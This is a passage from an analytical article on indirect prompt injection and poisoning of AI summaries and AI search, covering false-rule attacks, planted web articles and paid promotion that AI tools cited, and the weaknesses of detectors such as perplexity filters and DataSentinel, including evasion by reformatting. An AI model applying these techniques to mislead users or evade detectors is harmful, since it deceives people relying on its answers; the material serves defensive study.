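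The tests covered spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews, and counted how often the attack reversed a correct answer. On Gemma-3-27B, it succeeded for 93.7% to 96.1% of items, and warnings in the prompt made almost no difference. Without a warning, the Combined Attack reversed the answer for every negative review, but with one it did so for only 1.6%. The fake reasoning contributed much of the effect, since the false rules alone succeeded for 45.5% to 58.2% of items.

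Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model still obeyed its developer by adding four small requests to the instruction, such as answering in a certain format. Under the new attack, the model complied 98% of the time with three of the requests and 76% of the time with the fourth, which it often missed even without an attack. Under the older attacks, compliance never exceeded 49%. A shop that looks for signs of disobedience would therefore see few under the new attack.

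The results against trained defences are less uniform than the paper's summary of them, which speaks of success rates around 50%.

| Defence | Toxic comments | Negative reviews | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | 47.3% | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| SecAlign | 15.2% | 22.8% | 55.3% |

SecAlign gave considerable protection on two of the three tasks. On spam, an older attack that builds up to its order through a long invented conversation beat SecAlign 84.8% of the time, more often than false rules did. False rules expose a gap in these defences, but the evidence doesn't show that they always work better than orders.

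A false rule, like CorruptRAG's claim that older sources are outdated, falls between the two kinds of poison. It contains no instruction to do another task, but it influences how the model treats its data, which the developer normally decides.

Separating instructions from data more strictly would solve only part of this problem. A reviewer has no authority over how a shop summarises its reviews, and a model could learn to ignore any instructions he gives about it. But an assistant that answers questions about parental leave would be useless if it ignored every rule in its data, because it has to apply the rules in the retrieved passages, such as who qualifies and from what date.

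In all these tests, the attacker wrote into the item the model was judging, and the injected text came last. The data contained no one else's text. The experiments don't show whether one review with a false rule would change how a model summarises 99 others.

### What developers report

Most of these experiments used models much less advanced than those large companies now sell, and developers have worked hard on this problem. Their *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany new models, contain the most recent figures.

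OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trains its models against an automated attacker that improves by playing against them, and reports that the latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23%, so the share that succeeded fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. These results may somewhat overstate Astra's resistance, because the test attacks come from the same programme as those used in training. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the models that followed in November.

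Several developers quote tests by the security company Gray Swan, which are a useful outside check. The tests measure how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The figures below for Anthropic's models come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan has also launched a public tracker, covered in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

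| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | iAfrica |

Gray Swan may have used different sets of attacks for different rows, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large for this to explain. That gap matters in the kettle example because a shop that needs summaries for millions of products has good reason to choose a cheap model, and the most vulnerable model in the table is an open one that anyone can run.

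The number of attempts matters too. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded against that older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The lower real figures suggest that the model was nearly immune in some scenarios and weak in others. A rival who can post only one review can still practise on the same model in private first.

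Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 8.0% of the time with Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with added safeguards. For the newer Opus 4.8, VentureBeat quotes 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The higher rate without safeguards probably reflects stronger attacks rather than a weaker model, since VentureBeat's table shows that rate falling from one generation to the next. For Opus 5, the rate was 0% across 129 browser scenarios. A company that builds its own software around a model may not get the developer's added safeguards.

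People can also find attacks that automated tools miss. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 frontier models. They had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, which is harder than making it print a strange sentence. Every model failed at least sometimes. The full report (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI.

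Nearly all these tests measure whether an injection can make an agent take a harmful action. Gray Swan's scenarios involve stolen or deleted data, compromised systems and unauthorised payments. A model may well have learned to resist a request for someone's password better than a request to call a kettle useless. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference between settings, with GPT-5.6 resisting direct injections better than those that arrived through tools and outside content.

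The closest evidence on summaries comes from *Kill-Chain Canaries* (2026) by Haochuan Wang, who was not involved in *ObliInjection*. Wang marked injected instructions with a secret code and tracked them through 950 runs of multi-agent systems. At one stage, an agent summarises what it has read and stores the summary for later. With Claude, none of 164 injections got through this stage, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. GPT-4o-mini passed on 53% of injections. DeepSeek's model stopped all of them on one route into the system and none on another, so a good result in one application may not carry over to others.

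Based on these figures, a plain instruction in a kettle review would probably fail against the best current models. The figures are weaker evidence about a segment that an attacker has optimised for such a model over many thousands of queries, and weaker still about summaries from cheaper models.

### Why limits on actions don't protect a summary

Another group of defences restricts what the model can do, because it may sometimes obey injected instructions. An email assistant might lose permission to send files to new addresses after it reads a message from outside. The model may still follow an injected instruction to send files to such an address, but the attempt will fail. Asking the user for confirmation has a similar effect. According to OpenAI, a rule about when to ask first cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% in office tasks with confusing instructions and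 permissions, though these tasks did not involve an attacker.

Wang and colleagues point out that this approach doesn't apply to review summaries, news overviews or answers from retrieved passages, because these tasks don't require the model to take any outside action. The harm is the false summary, and blocking the model from writing summaries would also end the service.

Tool selection is a partial exception. The operator can limit what a tool does after the agent picks it, for example by denying it access to private files. But the agent must be free to choose tools, so these limits don't stop a developer who only wants the agent to pick his product over a competitor's.

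A shop could still check the form of a summary and reject any that is shorter than two sentences or mentions none of the kettle's features. This would have caught the four-word verdict in the ObliInjection tests. An attacker who expected such a check would have to make the model write a whole plausible paragraph. That is probably harder, because the loss adds up over every token of the response and a paragraph has many more tokens. The published tests used only short responses, so we don't know how much harder it is.

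## Tests on AI search and research products

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers built a collection and put the poisoned text in it. An attacker who wants to mislead people using ChatGPT or Google has to publish the text on the web. The text must then get past moderators, a search engine's ranking and the product's own selection of sources before a model reads it.

Evidence on how often this works comes from three sources. In simulations, researchers alter a web page's text on its way from the search engine to the model, which harms nobody but skips the step of publishing the text. Other researchers and some journalists have published false text on the live web, usually about an invented and harmless subject, and then asked the products about it. Marketers and attackers have also made real attempts, and we can often see the text they used but rarely how it affected the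 answers people got.

### Altering a page between the search and the model

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov simulated an attack on three open-source research agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used Google's search results and GPT-4o-mini. The 176 test questions covered 11 topics, such as cancelling a Comcast subscription or finding Mexican food in Austin.

They first ran the agents without any attack. User-generated pages, from eight sites including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, made up 16.7% of the addresses that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% for STORM and 23.4% for OmniThink. More than half of these pages were on Reddit. For every agent, at least 10 of the 11 groups of questions had a user-generated page that turned up for two or more questions, so an attacker could reach several differently worded questions through one page.

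For the attack, the researchers put their own software between the search engine and the agent. Whenever a search returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words promoting a fictional business to the short extract the agent would read. It changed nothing in other searches, and the researchers never posted the text anywhere.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Name in the report, if retrieved | Name in the report, all runs | Three pages altered, if retrieved | Three pages altered, all runs |
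|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of 38% to 51% as a share of the generated reports, but that range covers only runs in which the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, the fictional business appeared in 22% to 37% of reports. This test also assumed that the search engine would include the attacker's words in its extract. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end, and the business's name appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports when three pages were altered.

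Any report that contained the fictional name counted as a successful attack. In the Austin example, the fictional restaurant appears after several real ones, so the attack added a name to a list and didn't have to replace a correct answer.

The topic made a large difference. When the search returned the altered page, a fictional roadside assistance service appeared in 67% of Co-STORM's reports and all of STORM's, while an unknown cryptocurrency appeared in 30% of Co-STORM's and none of STORM's. A later test used 460 more varied questions about medical supplements, and 10% of Co-STORM's reports named a nonexistent compound. Retrieval was the main obstacle in that test, since only 21.5% of the searches returned an altered page.

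The team couldn't alter what commercial products retrieve, so it only counted their citations. User-generated pages received 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI Deep Research. An agent can read a page without citing it, so OpenAI's product may be more exposed than this suggests. Still, the count gives little reason to expect the open agents' results to apply to OpenAI's product.

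The team also chose topics where people value advice from other users, which favoured the attacker. WashU (2026), the news site of Washington University in St. Louis, reports on an audit of 55,393 Google searches about trending topics. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above the search results, relied less on user-generated content than the first page of ordinary results did. The overviews cited about eight sources on average, so a single planted page would have to compete with about seven others.

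The simulation doesn't fully support the headline of 404 Media's article, *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive on Reddit, and a test with real posts suggests that keeping one up could be a serious obstacle.

### An invented concept on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published real articles and waited for AI search tools to find them. The Fudan University team first asked ten tools a set of questions and recorded which sites the tools cited. Four of the tools (ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok and one the paper calls "Google AI") mostly serve the English-language web, and the other six mostly serve the Chinese-language web. Between six and ten of each tool's ten most cited sites let ordinary users publish.

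The team then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms. Both steps were easy or moderately difficult on 15 of them. Reddit was among the harder platforms, because many of its communities require new users to earn points before posting and readily delete posts. Yet Google AI and Grok cited Reddit more than any other site, and it was the main source of user-generated pages in the simulation.

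In April 2026, the team published an article on each of three topics on each of nine platforms, 27 in all. Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* describes the topics as a fictional "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a fictional keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The articles contained made-up names and numbers that had not appeared in any tool's answers before, so the team could recognise them in later answers. The team then asked every tool five questions on each topic daily for a week.

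| Topic | Tools that cited an article | Answers that cited an article | Citation rate after a tool's first citation | Planted details after a tool's first citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The last two columns cover each tool only from the day it first cited an article, so they omit tools that never cited one. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail.

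A citation doesn't mean the false text influenced the answer. From its first citation onward, Perplexity cited articles about the concept in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a planted detail. Grok cited them in 30 of 32 and repeated a detail in 17. These counts may miss some influence, since a tool could repeat an article's general claim without the made-up names and numbers.

### What the weaker topics suggest about competing evidence

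Among the four English-language tools, only Perplexity cited an article about junior programmers, and none cited one about the keyboard. The most likely reason is competition from other pages. People have written a great deal about AI and programming jobs, but nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so the articles about it had few relevant pages to outrank, and nothing in the model's input contradicted them.

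The keyboard and the concept were both fictional, so a new name can't be enough. But pages about real keyboards can help answer the keyboard questions, which were about suitability, comparisons and whether to buy. An attacker therefore seems to gain most when few legitimate pages answer the user's question, whether or not the product's name is new.

The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the topic, the amount of existing material and the type of question all changed together. The results for one tool, Qwen, also contradict it, because Qwen never cited an article on the invented concept but cited articles on both other topics on the first day.

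The attack worked better in a follow-up test. Liu, Hong and colleagues invented ten more topics, including products, places and foods, and published one post about each on three sites. For nine of the ten topics, at least one answer cited a post or repeated a planted detail. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. The keyboard's weak results therefore don't mean that attacks using invented products generally fail. But all ten topics were fictional, so the test is weak evidence about lies that contradict well-known facts.

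PPC Land covers an experiment with a more direct conflict between sources. In December 2025, the marketing software company Ahrefs reported that it had invented a maker of luxury paperweights, spread contradictory stories about it across the web, and put 56 questions to eight AI platforms. Almost every platform used the false stories, even though the invented company's official page denied them. The company had no customers or history, so its page had little more to support it than the false stories did. A real company with years of independent coverage might be better protected.

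New text can also get into AI answers on subjects that already have plenty of coverage. A marketer writing for Search Engine Land published a list of the best search marketing agencies in Sydney and included his own website. Within two weeks, AI tools were including the site when asked about the best agencies there. As in the restaurant example, he could be added to the answer without displacing anyone. However, he already worked in that business, and without a comparison we can't tell how much his list contributed.

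### A false article on a journalist's own site

Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, ran a simpler test in 2026. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he says he had received a tip that publishing an article on your own website could be enough to change what AI tools tell other people. He wrote a page that ranked technology journalists by hot dog eating ability and listed himself as a champion.

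Futurism reported that ChatGPT and Google's AI repeated the claim but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots sometimes noted that the page might be a joke. Germain then added a statement that it wasn't satire, which seemed to remove those caveats. That would fit the earlier results on claimed authority, but one informal test can't establish that the statement caused the change.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that hardly anyone had ever searched for the subject, so his page had almost no competition. The test shows that a single page can supply a false answer on a subject that almost no other pages cover, but not that a page could change what these tools say about a well-documented one.

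Germain's success also seems to conflict with a result from Fudan. The team there wrote matched pairs of articles about five little-known places, putting one of each pair on a site that AI tools often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the often-cited site produced the first citation or planted detail. When the team added more posts on the weaker sites, it took at least 20 before one appeared in an answer, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site still had no citations after a week. Those posts competed with an article on a site the tools favoured, whereas Germain's page had almost no competition. Search engines may also have ranked his site higher than a new one.

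Taking a page down doesn't immediately undo its effect. Liu, Hong and colleagues deleted all 27 articles after 11 days and kept asking questions for another four days. On the last day, Doubao, a Chinese tool, was still citing the deleted articles about the invented concept. It may have used old copies of the pages.

### Counting attempts in the wild

Planted instructions are easier to count than planted promotion because many of them use recognisable phrases. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* compiled 3,963 such phrases and searched for them in 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public web crawl from October 2025, finding 27,860 matches. Many were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection, so two reviewers grouped near-identical cases and sorted them by context. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Results from two search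 services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

Site owners wrote most of the 12,075 instructions, and users wrote only 220 (1.8%), for example in comments. The users' instructions were spread over 81 of the 285 affected sites, though, whereas one owner could repeat an instruction on thousands of pages. Of all the instructions, 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, including 502 that were demands for a positive review.

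The count probably understates the number of attempts, because the phrase list would have missed instructions in unusual wording and a public crawl doesn't include private email. The attempts seem to have had little effect. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, and only smaller models that received a page as plain text reached it. When the page's structure remained visible to the model, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. About half of the instructions were in technical headers that accompany a page, and an application that gives its model only the page's text would drop them.

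Liu, Hong and colleagues point out that paid promotion is harder to trace, because an AI answer shows the address of a cited page but not who paid for it. Marketers now sell *generative engine optimization*, or GEO, which aims to make a client more visible in AI answers. The Fudan team found 13 providers of GEO or closely related services, with advertised prices for English-language customers starting at $29 a month. It then paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote a fictional research technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, from accounts that had previously posted for unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its planted details. The test covered one purchase and one AI tool, so it gives no success rate, but it shows that a customer can spend $14 and get 13 pages that look like separate sources.

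After a draft of the simulation study became public, moderators of medical supplement forums said people were already planting text there to influence AI answers, and changed their rules in response. Their reports don't show how many of these posts reached an AI tool or changed what it recommended.

Falsehoods can also spread this way without an attacker. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop*, the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for industry news and getting details of a Google update that never happened. Perplexity's two sources were AI-written articles on marketing agencies' blogs. Ray suspects that one program made up a detail and others copied it until it seemed well supported.

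### How the companies responded

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search engine. Search Engine Journal also quotes Google's advice to website owners that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because Google's ranking systems favour good content and other systems block spam. The weak results for the junior programmers and the keyboard fit that advice, but Google AI's citations of the invented concept show that false articles could get through. The Fudan team queried the tools in March and April, before the clarification, so its results can't show whether Google's enforcement has improved since.

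The team disclosed its findings to the companies behind all ten tools. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google were among those that acknowledged receiving them, though that doesn't show whether they changed anything. Perplexity's chief executive responded to Ray's complaint about the nonexistent update by alerting his head of search. Months later, according to Ray, ChatGPT and Google's AI search still described the update as real.

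## Why fluent malicious segments are hard to spot

Moderators and search engines screen text before an application reads it. The application's operator can then run a detector on each segment before it enters the prompt. The detector computes a score for the segment and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Its *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of clean segments it flags, and its *miss rate* is the fraction of poisoned segments it does not flag. Both rates depend on what the score measures.

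### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If a segment consists of the tokens *w*₁, …, *w*_T, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ log P( *w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁ ) ), summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Suppose the model assigns the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0025, or about 4.5. If the last token's probability were 0.0001 instead, the perplexity would be about 30.

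A perplexity filter flags segments whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. It helps against text that no person would write, such as a jumble of keywords, but does little against a false passage written by GPT-4. A language model generates text by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, and other models trained on similar text mostly assign high probability to the same tokens. A fabricated complaint such as "the handle melted after a week" is therefore about as predictable as a real one such as "the lid stuck after a month".

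A perplexity filter may even remove clean texts more often than poisoned ones. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes a measurement that Zou and colleagues made on the PoisonedRAG texts. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned text has a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one, so a useless filter would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO, which means that on MS MARCO the poisoned text was more fluent in about 88% of pairs.

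An operator could reverse the filter to flag text that is too predictable. That would have worked fairly well on these texts, but GPT-4 generated all of them for one attack. Qian's poisoned documents had a slightly higher average perplexity than clean ones, so a reversed filter would have favoured them. It would also penalise legitimate documents that a careful editor or a language model had polished.

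### Telltale patterns

A detector can look for other features of known attacks, such as stock phrases or unusual repetition. The Ingest Guard, a filter of this kind built by Mohanty and colleagues, checks documents before they enter a collection. It combines scores for suspicious patterns and repeated words with a measure of the document's distance from the centre of the collection. The paper calls the repeated-word score a perplexity detector, although it involves no language model.

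The first test used the published PoisonedRAG texts, with five per question in a collection of 2.68 million passages. The guard blocked the poison for 99 of 100 questions. With the whole defence on, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%.

Then they tested an adaptive attacker who had read the description of the guard. This attacker changed only the formatting of the documents and kept the false claims word for word. All 500 documents passed the guard, and the attack succeeded for 62% of the questions with the defence and 56% without it. On HotpotQA the rates were 85% and 86%. (The defence has two later layers, which compare documents and models with one another, but they didn't make up for the loss of the first.)

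The guard's excellent first result depended on one formatting habit of the published attack. Every poisoned text scored exactly 0.5, which was also the threshold. This attacker was also weak, running no optimisation and querying no model. Mohanty and colleagues recall a similar result from an earlier machine learning study, in which ten proposed detectors of manipulated inputs all failed once attackers designed their inputs to evade them.

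### Why surface signals don't measure falsity

Two passages may be identical except that one gives a company's parental leave as 20 weeks and the other as 12. They have the same style, length and vocabulary, and nearly the same perplexity. Analyzing the wording cannot reveal which is false, because that depends on the company's actual policy. Mohanty and colleagues make the general point that "falsity is not a property any surface statistic measures".

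Embeddings don't help much either. The same paper cites RAGShield, a system whose developers studied an insider who edits a figure in a genuine document, such as by raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $15,500. The edited document's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original's, so a detector that looks for outliers among vectors would have almost no difference to detect. A whole planted document doesn't stand out either, since its vector, like those of genuine answers, is close to that of the user's question.

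A detector can find a false figure only by comparing it with something outside the passage. RAGShield extracts the numbers and checks them against a registry built from several sources and a calendar of when official figures normally change. This works for tax rules, which governments publish on a schedule, but there is no such registry for claims in product reviews, such as a report that a kettle's handle melted.

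### Detectors of instructions

Adversarial instructions give a detector an additional signal because they try to change what a model does. In *known-answer detection*, the defender puts an instruction before the segment, such as a request to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore what follows, and sends both to a separate model. If the reply doesn't contain the key, the segment probably contains an instruction that the model followed instead.

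An ordinary model isn't very reliable in this role, since it sometimes ignores an injected instruction and sometimes omits the key even when the data is clean. *DataSentinel* therefore trains the detection model for the job. The training alternates between two steps: an automated attacker writes injected text that the current detector fails to flag, and the detector learns to repeat the key after clean data and omit it after contaminated data. This deliberately makes the detector easy to distract, which would be a defect in the model that writes the answers.

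Neither method can find corrupted evidence. The review about the melted handle contains no instructions, so the detection model repeats the key and the review passes.

DataSentinel also has trouble with small pieces of text, even under a fixed attack. *PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu et al., 2025) tested it on data containing the handwritten Combined Attack. It seldom misclassified whole documents, but when the documents were split into short pieces and each was checked separately, it missed 81% of the contaminated pieces. Retraining it on such pieces reduced this to 63%. Many of the pieces held only part of an instruction, or only the data the instruction referred to, so the rates for whole reviews could be quite different.

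#### Judging a sentence by its context

The same sentence can be harmless in one prompt and malicious in another. "Forward the invoice to this address" is to be expected if the user asked the assistant to deal with unpaid invoices, but not if the user asked when lunch is. Most detectors process only the untrusted text, so they can't take the user's request into account.

Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, published a detector in August that includes the context. It represents each sentence *s*ⱼ in a document *s*, retrieved for a query *q*, by two vectors joined together:

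φ(*s*ⱼ) ∥ [ φ(*q*, *s*) − φ(*q*, *s* without *s*ⱼ) ]

Here φ is an embedding model. The first vector describes the sentence on its own, and the second describes how much it changes the combined meaning of the query and document. A small classifier uses both to estimate the probability that the sentence is malicious, and the software deletes sentences that score too high before the agent reads the document.

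Rewording is the main weakness of detectors like this, because the same instruction can be worded in many ways. Liu and colleagues therefore included altered attacks in the training data, either by shifting the vectors directly or by having a language model paraphrase the injected sentences. The operator can use more of this data, which generally makes the detector harder to evade, but the agent then completes fewer of its legitimate tasks.

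The paper reports that the detector beat earlier ones in usefulness, security "or both", under fixed attacks and adaptive paraphrasing. In some cases, then, it may have been safer but less useful than an earlier detector, or the reverse. The tests involved agents that can send money or leak data, where an instruction to do so stands out from the user's request. A false review would probably stand out much less, since complaints about a handle are normal in kettle reviews.

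#### ObliInjection against two detectors

Wang and colleagues tested perplexity filtering and DataSentinel on product reviews. They assumed an adaptive attacker who can also query the detector. The test set contained 10,000 clean reviews and 50 poisoned ones, each optimised for one of five open models.

They set the perplexity threshold to flag fewer than 1% of a separate sample of 10,000 clean reviews. In the test, the perplexity detector flagged 3.6% of the clean reviews and missed 92.6% of the poisoned segments. DataSentinel flagged only 0.2% of the clean reviews but missed 79.6% of the poisoned segments. The miss rates are rough because there were so few poisoned segments, but neither detector came close to blocking most of them. The segments still hijacked the summary in 85.5% to 100% of trials, depending on the model.

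The perplexity filter flagged poisoned reviews about twice as often as clean ones (7.4% against 3.6%), so a flag from it is only weak evidence of poisoning. DataSentinel flagged poisoned reviews about a hundred times as often as clean ones, so its flags are strong evidence, even though it misses most attacks. Adaptive attacks may not explain all of its misses, since it also missed many contaminated pieces under the fixed Combined Attack.

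### Signals inside the model

A detector can also examine how the model processes a segment. Each layer of the model produces long lists of numbers called activations. A researcher can record the activations for many clean and poisoned examples and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *RevPRAG* was an early detector that used activations, rather than the text itself, to identify poisoned passages.

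In principle, probing a model's activations can reveal things that the wording doesn't. If a passage contradicts something the model learned in training, the conflict may leave a trace in the activations. Probing can't help with a private fact, such as one company's parental leave. A probe may also inherit the model's mistakes, such as the tendency to judge a text's source by its style, which Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found.

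Liu and colleagues' paper on the context-aware detector describes two newer methods, from 2025, that look for injected instructions in the internal states of the model they protect. Both need full access to that model and a probe trained for it. A shop that rents a commercial model through an API can't read its activations, and a shop that runs its own model has to retrain the probe whenever it changes models. A shop could instead run a probe on a smaller open model, but that model may react differently from the one the shop uses.

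It is less clear how well probes withstand an adaptive attacker. Mohanty and colleagues note that RevPRAG's evaluation didn't include an attacker who adapts to the property RevPRAG detects, and the Ingest Guard's results show how much such adaptation can matter.

### False alarms add up

Even a detector with low error rates can be impractical if it has to check many segments. Suppose that it flags 1% of clean segments and that its errors are independent of one another. The probability that a prompt with 100 clean reviews contains at least one flagged review is

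1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The detector would raise an alarm for 63% of products that nobody had attacked. In practice, errors tend to cluster. If the detector tends to flag coffee enthusiasts' jargon, for example, it will flag many reviews of the same espresso machine. Fewer products would then trigger alarms, but the number of flagged reviews would stay the same.

The next question is how many of the flags are right. Suppose 1 segment in 10,000 is poisoned and the detector catches 90% of those. In a million reviews there are 100 poisoned ones, and it catches 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean reviews, which is 9,999. The fraction of correct flags is

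90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.009

or about 0.9%. A team of moderators would have to read more than a hundred flagged reviews to find one that was poisoned. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one clean review in 11,000.

The same calculation works for the two detectors in the ObliInjection test.

| Detector | Poisoned segments caught | False alarms | Clean 100-review prompts with a flag | Correct flags if 1 in 10,000 is poisoned |
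|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 90% | 1% | 63% | 0.9% |
| Perplexity | 7.4% | 3.6% | 97% | 0.02% |
| DataSentinel | 20.4% | 0.2% | 18% | 1.0% |

DataSentinel's flags are about as trustworthy as the hypothetical detector's, although it catches far fewer attacks, because it also raises far fewer false alarms.

Checking a whole collection in advance is even harder. The 500 poisoned texts in the *TriShieldRAG* tests were among 2.68 million passages, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag roughly 27,000 clean passages.

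The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with a flagged segment. If the software silently drops it, nobody has to check it, and a summary of 100 reviews loses 1% of its material. In a retrieval system, though, the dropped passage may be the only one that answers the question. A perplexity filter is also likely to remove honest reviews with bad spelling or unusual vocabulary, and so to exclude some customers more often than others.

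### Why people miss them too

Moderators and users have different information, and neither group has enough to spot a malicious segment. A moderator sees review 57 but not the prompt it will enter or the resulting summary. On its own, the review is one customer's complaint about a handle, and the shop can't delete every complaint it can't confirm. Qian's volunteers likewise expected most of his fluent false passages to pass an initial check.

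Coordinated passages are even harder to judge one by one. A moderator who sees one of the six passages in a group like Lee and Kim's has no reason to suspect the other five exist, especially if they appear on different sites.

The user sees the answer but usually not the segments behind it. A summary such as "Customers say the handle can melt" reads the same whether one reviewer reported it or thirty did. An employee asks about parental leave because she doesn't know the answer, so "12 weeks" won't strike her as wrong. If she opens a source the assistant cites, she will find a passage that says 12 weeks, which will look like confirmation.

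A hijacked summary is easier to notice if it is one blunt sentence, as in the ObliInjection tests. But attackers can avoid such obvious output, as participants did in the competition Dziemian describes, where attacks had to go unnoticed.

### Finding the segment afterwards

Sometimes a person does notice the mistake. The employee plans 12 weeks of leave, her manager tells her she gets 20, and she reports the assistant's answer. The operator wants to know which segment caused the mistake, to remove it and find out who wrote it.

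#### PromptLocate

Jia and colleagues designed PromptLocate for data that the operator already knows contains an injected instruction. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, and a version of DataSentinel that they retrained on short pieces of text. It doesn't need the wrong answer or access to the model that gave it.

The method first cuts the data into pieces wherever the meaning changes sharply from one word to the next. It can skip this step for reviews, since each one is already a piece. It then looks for the shortest run of pieces, counted from the beginning, that the detector flags. Suppose there are ten reviews and the seventh is poisoned. The detector checks reviews 1 to 5 and finds nothing, so the poisoned review must come later. It flags reviews 1 to 8, then 1 to 7, but not 1 to 6, so review 7 must contain the instruction. This search took four checks, and one over 100 reviews would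 take about seven. The method removes the review it found and repeats the search until the detector flags nothing.

An injected prompt may also contain data for the injected task, which the detector tends to overlook. To find it, PromptLocate examines the pieces after the instruction and asks whether they make the text that follows less likely. If *A* is the text before the suspect pieces, *B* the suspect pieces and *C* the text after them, it computes

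score = log P(*C* | *A*) − log P(*C* | *A* ∥ *B*)

where P also takes the developer's instruction into account. A positive score means that *C* follows more naturally when *B* is absent, so *B* probably doesn't belong there. The method then confirms that the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 30 Amazon products. Each product had seven clean reviews and three consecutive reviews that together contained one injected prompt. The table shows the false-alarm rate followed by the miss rate.

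| Method | Combined Attack | Neural Exec |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel, one review at a time | 60% / 69% | 19% / 82% |
| Retrained DataSentinel, one review at a time | 44% / 32% | 68% / 64% |
| PromptLocate | 1% / 2% | 0% / 4% |

The last two rows use the same retrained detector, so the improvement comes from how PromptLocate uses it. A fragment of an instruction means little on its own, but the detector can recognise it when the input also includes the earlier reviews.

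The first row is harder to interpret. A detector that reads one review at a time should flag the same clean reviews whichever attack is in the others, but its false-alarm rate was 60% in one test and 19% in the other. In Wang and colleagues' test, DataSentinel flagged only 0.2% of clean reviews. A detector's false-alarm rate on one set of reviews evidently can't be assumed to hold for another.

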